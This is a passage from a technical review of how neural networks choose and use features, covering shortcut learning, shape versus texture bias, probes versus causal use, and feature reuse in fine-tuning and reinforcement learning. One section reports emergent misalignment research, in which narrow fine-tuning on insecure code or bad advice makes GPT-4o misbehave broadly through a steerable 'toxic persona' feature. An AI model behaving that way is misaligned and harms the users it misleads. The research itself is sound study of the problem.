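$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

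Reliance here is the network's agreement with the shortcut minus its agreement with the core feature. Bias is zero when the network balances the two features as the optimal classifier does.

If the shortcut predicts 85% of labels correctly, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. If the shortcut predicts 78% correctly, the optimal classifier gives it no weight. The shortcut alone is still far better than guessing, but the core feature already contains all of the shortcut's information about the label.

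On data built to separate availability from predictivity, networks relied more on the more available feature when the features were equally predictive. When the shortcut feature was much more available, they could rely on it more even if it was less predictive. One such network had a bias toward the shortcut of 0.53. This bias increased with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in linear networks, which showed relatively little.

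Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. They controlled the circle's availability through its size. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied on it too much, even if it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the background affected the network far more than it would an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at identifying birds in front of the wrong background.

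These experiments support the claim that ease of extraction matters in its own right. But in real images, "availability" is partly a label for whatever predictivity doesn't explain. If a network relies too much on the background, calling the background more available explains this only if something else about the background predicts that reliance, as its size and colour did here.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

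The neural tangent kernel is one way to calculate availability without first seeing which feature the network uses. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In very wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training, so researchers can use it to predict the whole course of learning.

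An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across inputs that changes in size but not shape during training. With squared error, the part of the error that matches a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. A network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculated these patterns for linear networks trained on data that form clusters. Most examples belong to clusters that share a shortcut feature, and the rest belong to clusters without it. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, a cluster with a share $\pi_k$ of the data has the eigenvalue and final weight

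$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. The table applies these formulas to a cluster with 45% of the data and one with 5%.

| Variance within clusters | How many times faster the network learns the common feature | Final weight, common | Final weight, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.8 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
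| 1 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A network doesn't always end up relying more on the feature it learns faster. When the clusters are tight, it learns the common feature much faster than the rare one but eventually gives them nearly equal weight. When the clusters are scattered, the difference in learning speed is smaller, but the common feature keeps its advantage.

Lim and colleagues also prove that, with a very strong penalty, spectral decoupling balances features in the same way as training with squared error. The last column shows that squared error can still give the rare feature little weight. Some researchers had blamed shortcut learning mainly on cross-entropy because it keeps rewarding larger margins. The proof shows that limiting the margin doesn't always remove the preference, but it doesn't contradict the improvements that Pezeshki and colleagues measured with milder penalties.

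The preference that Lim and colleagues found in linear networks is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that such networks are nearly unbiased, because the two studies varied different things. Hermann and colleagues changed how large a feature was in the input, which a linear network can offset by adjusting a weight. Lim and colleagues changed how many examples contained the feature. Their networks' final weights are the best linear fit to the training data, so part of the preference comes from the data and would remain even with perfect training.

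For a nonlinear test, Lim and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how closely labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. Labels based on the shortcut matched better than the true labels, as the theory predicts. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's mistakes, so the network's agreement with those labels is expected, but the labels' match with the kernel is separate evidence.

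*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies a related argument to transformers. It proposes that the loss curves more steeply along directions for syntax than along directions for meaning, so syntax dominates the gradient and meaning takes much longer to learn, which the paper calls starvation. In its simplified model, however, the network learns each direction independently, and removing the syntactic features would not make it learn the others faster at the same learning rate. The derivation therefore explains slow learning better than starvation in Pezeshki and colleagues' sense.

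### Do image networks depend on texture?

The best-known claim about feature preferences in real networks is that image classifiers use texture where people use shape. It concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The main evidence was the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The score counts only answers that match one of the two:

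$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

CNNs usually chose the texture, while people usually chose the shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this test measures which feature a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it depends on either one to recognise ordinary images. They also criticise the images, in which the texture filled the background as well as the object, giving it a larger area, and often carried colour and fragments of the original outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which could have drawn their attention to shape.

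They instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to grey. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

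The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained. ResNet-50 is a widely used CNN, which the researchers tested with basic training and with a longer, modern recipe that uses more varied images. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are also CNNs. ViT is a transformer for images, and CLIP is a ViT trained to match images with captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
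|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, in every network and in people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The same architecture kept 28% or 62% of its accuracy depending on how it was trained, so architecture alone doesn't determine this dependence. In a larger test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them.

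The results also varied by type of image. Networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. This makes sense, since colour matters in diagnosing skin disease, and a field of crops may have no distinctive outline.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, so Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges on the intact image as a control. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling. Moving the pieces therefore caused much of the loss in accuracy, but the edges also contributed.

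A more serious problem is that the two kinds of suppression may not be equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling an image in a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of its shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of its texture information. A larger drop in performance from shuffling could therefore mean that networks rely more on shape, or that shuffling removes more of the information that identifies the object. Ablations have the same problem, because their effect depends on what replaces the feature as well as on the feature itself.

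Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories before and after a change to the images. They used blurring to disrupt texture and a smooth distortion, instead of shuffling, to disrupt shape. When the two changes reduced this separation equally, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they rely more on texture.

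But matching the damage accounts for only part of this reversal. Even at the unmatched settings that Jiang and colleagues tested first, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under distortion. Replacing shuffling with distortion and using a stronger filter for texture may therefore have changed the result even without matching. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the loss that the study attributes to texture may come from shape.

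A third approach shows networks each feature almost alone. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built separate shape and texture images from 20 categories and measured how highly the network ranked the right label among all its answers. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. One problem with the older score is that it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

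Kim and colleagues chose categories that people can recognise from shape or texture alone, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so their balance between shape and texture may not hold for ordinary photographs. Of the three tests, one measures which feature the network follows when features conflict, another how much accuracy depends on each feature, and the third how useful each feature is on its own. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still need shape for most photographs. The evidence no longer supports the broad claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture instead of shape, but it doesn't establish that shape matters more either, because the ranking changes with how the features are suppressed.

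### When an easy feature becomes a shortcut

Relying on an easy feature is harmless if that feature still predicts the answer wherever people use the network. A satellite image classifier that recognises farmland by its texture may not need any other feature. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can even protect a network from overfitting, by stopping it from learning weak features that happen to fit the training examples.

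The same preference is a shortcut if the feature stops predicting the answer in conditions that matter. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get a perfect score on the book by following the arrows or by learning to play chess. Once it follows the arrows, further training does little to teach it chess, so it fails on a board without arrows.

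A network can learn a shortcut even when nothing has gone wrong in training. On Colored MNIST, colour was more predictive than shape during training, so an optimal classifier would also have relied on colour and failed when the colours were reversed. The training data alone could not show which feature would stay predictive. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the networks relied on the background more than the training data justified, so an optimal classifier would have done better.

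More data helps in some of these cases but not all. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, where a description is a rule plus a list of corrections. Suppose a simple feature takes 10 bits to describe and predicts 90% of labels, while a complex one takes 200 bits and predicts 99%. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per example with the simple feature and 0.08 with the complex one, so the complex feature gives the shorter description only after about 490 examples.

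A larger training set can therefore make the network stop using the simple feature if that feature is a shortcut. But it can make the network worse if the simple feature is the reliable one and the complex one is an accident of how people collected the data. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data switched between features in the order this theory predicts.

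## When does a network start to use a feature it already represents?

An image classifier could represent both a bird and the water behind it but base its answer on the water alone. The bird would still be decodable from the activations. The classifier may start to use the bird later in training, or it may never do so.

A choice between two words shows what has to change before a network uses such a feature. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". If $h$ is the final state of the residual stream and $w$ is a word's list of readout weights, the model prefers "are" when this margin is positive:

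$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

Let $h$ be (1, 0.5) after a plural subject and (1, −0.5) after a singular one, so that a probe can read the subject's number perfectly from the second entry. If the difference between the two lists of weights is (−1, 0), the margin is −1 in both cases. The model then always chooses "is", which is right half the time. If the difference changes to (−0.2, 1), the margins are 0.3 and −0.7, and the model is always right, even though $h$ hasn't changed. Training could also fix the problem by changing $h$ so that number lies along a direction the readout already uses.

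### Information that finished networks do not use

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* examined a 12-layer image transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. The network splits an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each one, plus a list for an extra token that gathers information from the patches. It computes its answer from that extra token.

In the last few layers, a probe could recover the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. Although the additional token contained the count by the middle layers, replacing its activation changed the answer only in the last layers.

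The network's layout explains part of this. After the last attention module, no information can pass from a patch to the additional token, so the patch's contents can no longer affect the answer. In the middle layers, attention may still be writing new information into the additional token, which would undo a replacement. The paper presents this account as preliminary. One result supports it: moving one object's middle-layer activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The network therefore used the count at some places but not at others.

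A probe can also read features that have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements wrongly, and studied a probe for truth. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by the dot product of each feature's direction with the probe's weights and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

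Ablating 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that only the probe weighted highly changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe's own output moved much more when the researchers ablated the features from its list alone.

The contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used gradients of the answer to choose features and then tested whether ablating those features changed the answer. When they ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and a rarely active feature contributes little to the probe or the model, whatever its weight. Ablating 16 features chosen by weight and activation together changed 17.6% of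 answers, compared with 6.1% for weight alone. The study is therefore better evidence against judging features by a probe's weights than against the probe itself.

### Variance is a poor guide to use

A network can rely equally on two features even when one accounts for much more of the variation in its activations. Suppose the readout adds up two features. The first takes the values 3 and −3 and has a readout weight of 1, while the second takes the values 1 and −1 and has a weight of 3. Each moves the output by 3 in either direction, so the network relies on them equally. But their variances are 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the variation.

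Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, produced such gaps in trained networks. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. As described earlier, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in this network than the hard one.

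To check that the network used both features, the researchers took the difference between the average states with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. These pushes flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, except when the push along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller push, as the example with weights of 1 and 3 would predict, because a push has to exceed 3 to reverse the sign of the larger feature but only 1 to reverse the smaller.

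The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. Growth in a feature's variance therefore doesn't mean the network is still learning to compute it. Part of the gap between the two features came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arose because a network can build a hard feature out of several intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

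Frequency matters too, since features present in 10% of examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. No simple correction would work for every network, because the feature that takes up the most variance can depend on the architecture. In image networks without residual connections it was colour, the easiest feature to learn, while in ResNets trained on the same task it was shape.

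These differences can mislead anyone who simplifies a network by keeping only its largest directions of variation. In the network with two outputs, the top two directions captured the easy feature but almost nothing of the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that standard measures of similarity make a network trained on both features look much like one trained on the easy feature alone.

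### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tested whether retraining only the last layer of a network could make it use a feature it had neglected. They studied image classifiers that had learned a misleading cue, such as the background in the Waterbirds photographs. They retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. The retrained classifiers did much better on birds in front of the wrong background, about as well as classifiers trained with methods designed to prevent reliance on the cue.

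This was strong evidence that the original networks had represented the birds well enough to recognise them, but that the readout had given the background too much weight. For example, suppose the bird and the background each contribute 1 or −1 to the last layer. A readout with a weight of 0.3 on the bird and 1 on the background follows the background whenever they disagree. Retraining the readout can reverse the weights without changing either feature. However, the new images showed which cue was reliable, which the original data did not.

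### How the readout develops

In a language model, the readout changes throughout training, and so do the states it reads. When a model starts to choose the right word, either change could be responsible. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separate them by writing the change in a token's score between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

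The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. Scoring states from one checkpoint with the readout from another isolates the readout's contribution. If a later readout gives better answers from the same states, the earlier readout was limiting the model's performance.

They applied this readout swap to Pythia, a family of language models with many checkpoints saved over 143,000 training steps. The main test was the choice between "are" and "is". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final state identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy, but the model chose the right verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both scores were 100%. A probe on the untrained network scored 60%, so most of the later probe's success came from the network's training.

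Swapping the readout did not close this gap. He and colleagues tried readouts from other points in training on the states from step 512, and these did no better than chance. Even much later readouts failed, so a slow readout can't be the whole explanation. The states themselves had to change so that number lay along a direction one of the readouts used.

Readout swaps did help with ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, using the readout from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats on states from step 256 and by 0.15 on states from step 512. But only 2.3% of these predictions were for English text, although the training data were mostly English. For English at step 256, the best available readout lowered the loss by only 0.05, and the readout from step 1,000 raised it by 0.73. The large average gain therefore reflects languages that were rare in training, and for English the readout lagged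 only slightly.

Some gaps between the accuracy of probes and of the model's answers remained at the end of training. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B. The model always chooses between two words, so guessing would score 50%.

| Choice | Probe, before training | Probe, after training | Model's answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 100% | 100% |
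| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| Right name in the name task | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger of two numbers | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Smaller of two numbers | 86% | 100% | 45% |

The numerical results are weaker evidence of unused information than they appear, because the probe was already 86% accurate on an untrained network. It could have learned a value for each number from its token, even if the model never compared the two numbers. The second row is better evidence, particularly in Pythia-1B, where the probe's accuracy rose from 56% to 100% while the model's reached 79%.

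Not every feature showed a lag. In choices between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the model improved together, and at step 2,000 the model was slightly ahead, at 90% to the probe's 85%.

### A short period of reorganisation

He and colleagues also examined the readout weights directly. They fitted one sparse dictionary to every token's weights at 32 checkpoints, letting each feature's direction and size change over time. They combined six measures of change, including how far the directions rotated, into one score. In all three sizes of Pythia tested, this score peaked between step 512 and about step 1,600, which is 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training.

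The weights also became more organised by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes trained on each token's readout weights could recognise all 35 categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. Median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end.

The timing could partly reflect the training schedule, because the window includes the end of the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and schedule, the score peaked 1 to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but that peak was not clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.12).

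To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, the researchers trained small models with 31 million parameters. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual value, the usual value, or four times the usual value. The typical readout feature reached its greatest size at step 128 in the slow run, step 64 in the normal run and step 32 in the fast run. Halving the warm-up in the normal run did not change when this happened.

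The readout's speed also affected how long the model represented information before using it in its predictions. In these runs, the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. Early in training, the gap between the probe and the model's own predictions was larger when the readout was slower. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slow run and by step 1,024 in the others. Swapping readouts between checkpoints also gave the expected result. In the slow run, the readout from step 512 lowered the loss on states from step 256 by 0.91 nats, while in the fast run each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

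The network with two weights in a row suggests why a faster readout would help. If the second weight $b$ learns $k$ times as fast as the first weight $a$, and both start small, $b$ soon grows to about $\sqrt{k}\,a$. The strength $u = ab$ then follows

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2\sqrt{k}\; u\,(s - u)$$

Making only the readout four times as fast therefore doubles the speed of the whole path, because a larger $b$ also sends a larger gradient back to $a$. The 31M runs show the same factor of two at each step, but this may be a coincidence because they use the AdamW optimiser, which does not follow the simple gradient rule. The equation also shows that the experiment can't isolate the readout completely, because speeding it up changes how the earlier layers learn.

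The fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's after 0.27 billion tokens, but all the runs ended within 0.06 nats of one another after 10 billion. An early comparison could make a training method look better just because the readout learns sooner. He and colleagues trained each version only once. The readout also holds about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in large models.

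### Why a readable feature may not steer the model

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) proposes a longer delay between representing a feature and using it. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At every checkpoint, probes for the target variable scored at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 on the same scale and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

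Xun then tried to steer the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations at one layer. Xun measured the change in the correct token's score minus its strongest competitor's, and compared it with the effects of adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative and came from steps 1,000 and 2,000. The only clear positive effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000.

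If the scores were roughly normal, about two of the 48 effects would fall outside that range by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. The five exceptions are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond chance, although Xun points out that the negative ones cluster early in training. The steering test was also less sensitive in larger models. In the two largest, the typical effect of a random direction was bigger than the largest average effect of a unit-length push along the probe's direction in any model. However, Xun reports that where the effect was null, stronger pushes within the range tested made no difference.

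The result shows that a good direction for reading a feature can be a poor one for changing the answer. The models may still have been using the feature. Suppose a layer has the state $h = (y + n, n)$, where $y$ is the feature and $n$ is unrelated variation. The best probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. If the next layer computes $h_1 + h_2$, its output is $y + 2n$, which rises by 1 when $y$ rises by 1. But a push along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. The steering test would show no effect even though the network uses the feature.

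In real models, the choice of direction matters. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tried to change which category a model assigned to something, such as making it treat Paris as part of Germany. On Llama 3.1 8B, directions from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded 35% of the time and directions derived from gradients of the model's computation succeeded 56% of the time, while random directions almost never did. So when a classifier's direction fails, a different direction might still control the feature.

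The gap between reading and steering sometimes remained, however. For categories of living things in Qwen3 14B, the gradient-based directions identified the right category 80% of the time but changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues edited the state at every layer, so a poor choice of layer is less likely to explain the result. Still, testing a finite set of directions cannot prove that the model does not use a feature.

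### Probes that succeed without training

Early success with a probe is also ambiguous, because the probe may be relying on surface cues. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) demonstrates this with the Collatz rule, which halves a number $n$ if it is even and replaces it with $3n + 1$ if it is odd. A transformer received the digits of $n$ in base 8 and had to write the digits of the result. Its encoder turned the input into internal states, and its decoder produced the output from those states.

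| What the probe reads | Remainder when $n$ is divided by 16 | First digit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits themselves | 100% | 61% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85% |
| Encoder after 2,000 steps | 100% | 94% |
| Encoder after 160,000 steps | 100% | 99.5% |

In base 8, the remainder depends only on the last two digits, so any encoder that preserves them passes the first test. A researcher who probed only trained checkpoints would see perfect accuracy at every one and might conclude that the network learned the remainder very early. The first digit of the result can depend on many input digits, and training improves the probe's accuracy on that digit.

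Xun's earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so we can't tell how much of the probes' success came from training. The results for "are" and "is" at step 512 are stronger evidence that use lags behind representation, because He and colleagues compared the model with an untrained network and measured use by the model's own answers. That measure didn't require finding a steering direction.

### Following features across checkpoints

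Another approach is to follow individual features and measure their effects as training proceeds. A sparse autoencoder trained separately on each checkpoint would find a different set of features each time, which makes it hard to tell whether two of them are the same. A crosscoder avoids this by using one list of feature activations $f$ to reconstruct the states $x_c$ of every checkpoint $c$:

$$\hat{x}_c = W_c\, f + b_c$$

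Each checkpoint has its own matrix $W_c$, so a feature can be strong at one checkpoint and almost absent at another while remaining the same entry in $f$.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three language models with about a billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in the models' accuracy or activations. For each feature, they estimated how much ablating it would reduce the model's preference for the grammatical verb, using integrated gradients instead of real ablations. They then expressed a feature's effect at one checkpoint as a share of its total effect:

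$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect}_c|}{\sum_{k} |\text{effect}_k|}$$

In Pythia, a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. A feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, features for broader grammatical categories replaced early features that responded to particular words or fragments. Many features gained or lost importance after 4 billion tokens, even though accuracy had levelled off, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't mean that a model still relies on the same features.

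BLOOM showed a similar change across languages. After 6 billion training tokens, some of the important features worked only in particular languages. By 341 billion, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of their most important features, while Arabic and Hindi shared fewer. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is because agreement is more complex in those two languages, but the difference in script could also contribute.

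The shares don't show the overall size or the sign of a feature's effects. A feature with effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 gets the same shares as one with effects of 0.003, 0.001 and 0. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both. The study selected features with large effects, which addresses the problem of size but not of sign.

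The method could measure the lag between representation and use by comparing how a feature's strength in $W_c$ and its effect on the answer change over training. Bayazit and colleagues concentrate on the effects, so their results show at which of a few checkpoints a feature affects the answer, but not how long the model had already represented it. A related crosscoder study by Ge and colleagues used activations from 800 million tokens, twice as many as Bayazit and colleagues used.

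### A new decoder on an old encoder

A network can also represent a feature without making it easy to use. To test how useful a trained encoder's features were, Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the encoder of a Collatz model and trained a new decoder from scratch. The encoder had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 training numbers, the new decoder reached 96% accuracy on numbers that the encoder had not trained on. A decoder trained with a frozen random encoder reached 27%, and a whole model trained from scratch for the same time reached 37%.

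The trained encoder's advantage depended on having few examples. With 50,000 training numbers, a decoder on a random encoder reached 99% accuracy after 2,750 steps, while one on the trained encoder took 5,000 to 6,000. The random encoder must therefore have preserved the information needed for the task, but training put that information in a form that let a decoder learn the rule from much less data. All of these runs used the same learning rate, and a different one might have suited the random encoder better.

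The encoder kept improving in this respect after the model could already do the task. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a new decoder on the encoder from each of several checkpoints for 1,000 steps, again with 1,000 numbers. The original model began to answer new numbers correctly near step 44,000, long after it had fit its training set, a delay known as grokking.

| Encoder taken from step | New decoder's accuracy |
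|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 200,000 | 93% |
| 500,000 | 94% |

After 2,000 steps, a probe could read the first digit of the result with 94% accuracy, but a new decoder got only 30% of results right. The decoder had the harder task, because it had to write every digit correctly and had limited time and data. Even so, the comparison suggests that an early probe can greatly overstate how ready a representation is for use. The checkpoint experiment used one random seed, so the exact timing is uncertain.

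## Does later training reuse the features that earlier training built?

Most language models go through several rounds of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

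A model that behaves differently after fine-tuning may have learned new features, or it may be using old ones more or less than before. Features with large weights receive larger updates, so training should strengthen an existing feature that helps with the new task before building an alternative.

### Models compared before and after fine-tuning

Some early evidence came from a 2024 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, in which Llama-7B had to keep track of which object was in which box. Versions of the model fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, did better at this task. They used largely the same circuit as the original model, but the circuit's parts worked more accurately.

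A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. To find the features behind it, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4o's activations through a sparse autoencoder before and after such fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The one that stood out, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in the pretraining data on quotations from morally questionable characters.

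Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored its good behaviour, which suggests that training on the bad examples hadn't built anything large and new.

The comparison of activations is biased towards finding reuse, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. The autoencoder can therefore describe changes only in terms of directions that the original model used. It would leave a new feature in its reconstruction error or spread it over several old ones. The steering result doesn't have this problem. Pushing the original model along an existing direction was enough to produce misalignment, so the fine-tuning didn't need to create a new feature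 for it, though it could still have created some.

A crosscoder fitted to two models can represent features that exist in only one of them, but it can also show such differences where none exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Training a standard crosscoder penalises a feature's size in each model, so the crosscoder may set a small but real contribution to zero. Many features that it listed as exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model. A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule largely avoided this error and still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for refusing requests, false information and personal questions to the model.

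This is the best evidence in this section that fine-tuning can create features. But a direction that appears only in the chat model could be a new combination of older features. For example, a base model's training text contains many refusals, so the model could have features related to refusal even if it had no single direction for deciding to refuse.

### Why reinforcement learning favours what a model already does

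RL has a further reason to build on existing behaviour, which is that a model can be rewarded only for answers it actually produces. Suppose a model chooses between several actions, each with a score $\theta_i$, and its probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If action $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$, gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score in proportion to

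$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The second factor, called the advantage, is how much better the action is than average. The first is how often the model takes it.

Suppose a model chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4. Each action's update is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ and $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$. The first two actions are equally good, but the first gets three times the update because the model takes it three times as often. Similarly, how much a feature grows depends on how strong it already is.

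The table follows this example with very small steps.

| Stage of training | First good action | Second good action | Failure | Ratio of the good actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 90% success | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 99% success | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |

The second action's score never falls. Its probability falls late in training because the first action's score grows faster.

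Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used this model to study how a language model's state before RL might affect what it learns. The group proved that when two actions are tied for best, at least one worse action is available, and the training steps are tiny, training always increases the probability of the initially more likely best action relative to the other.

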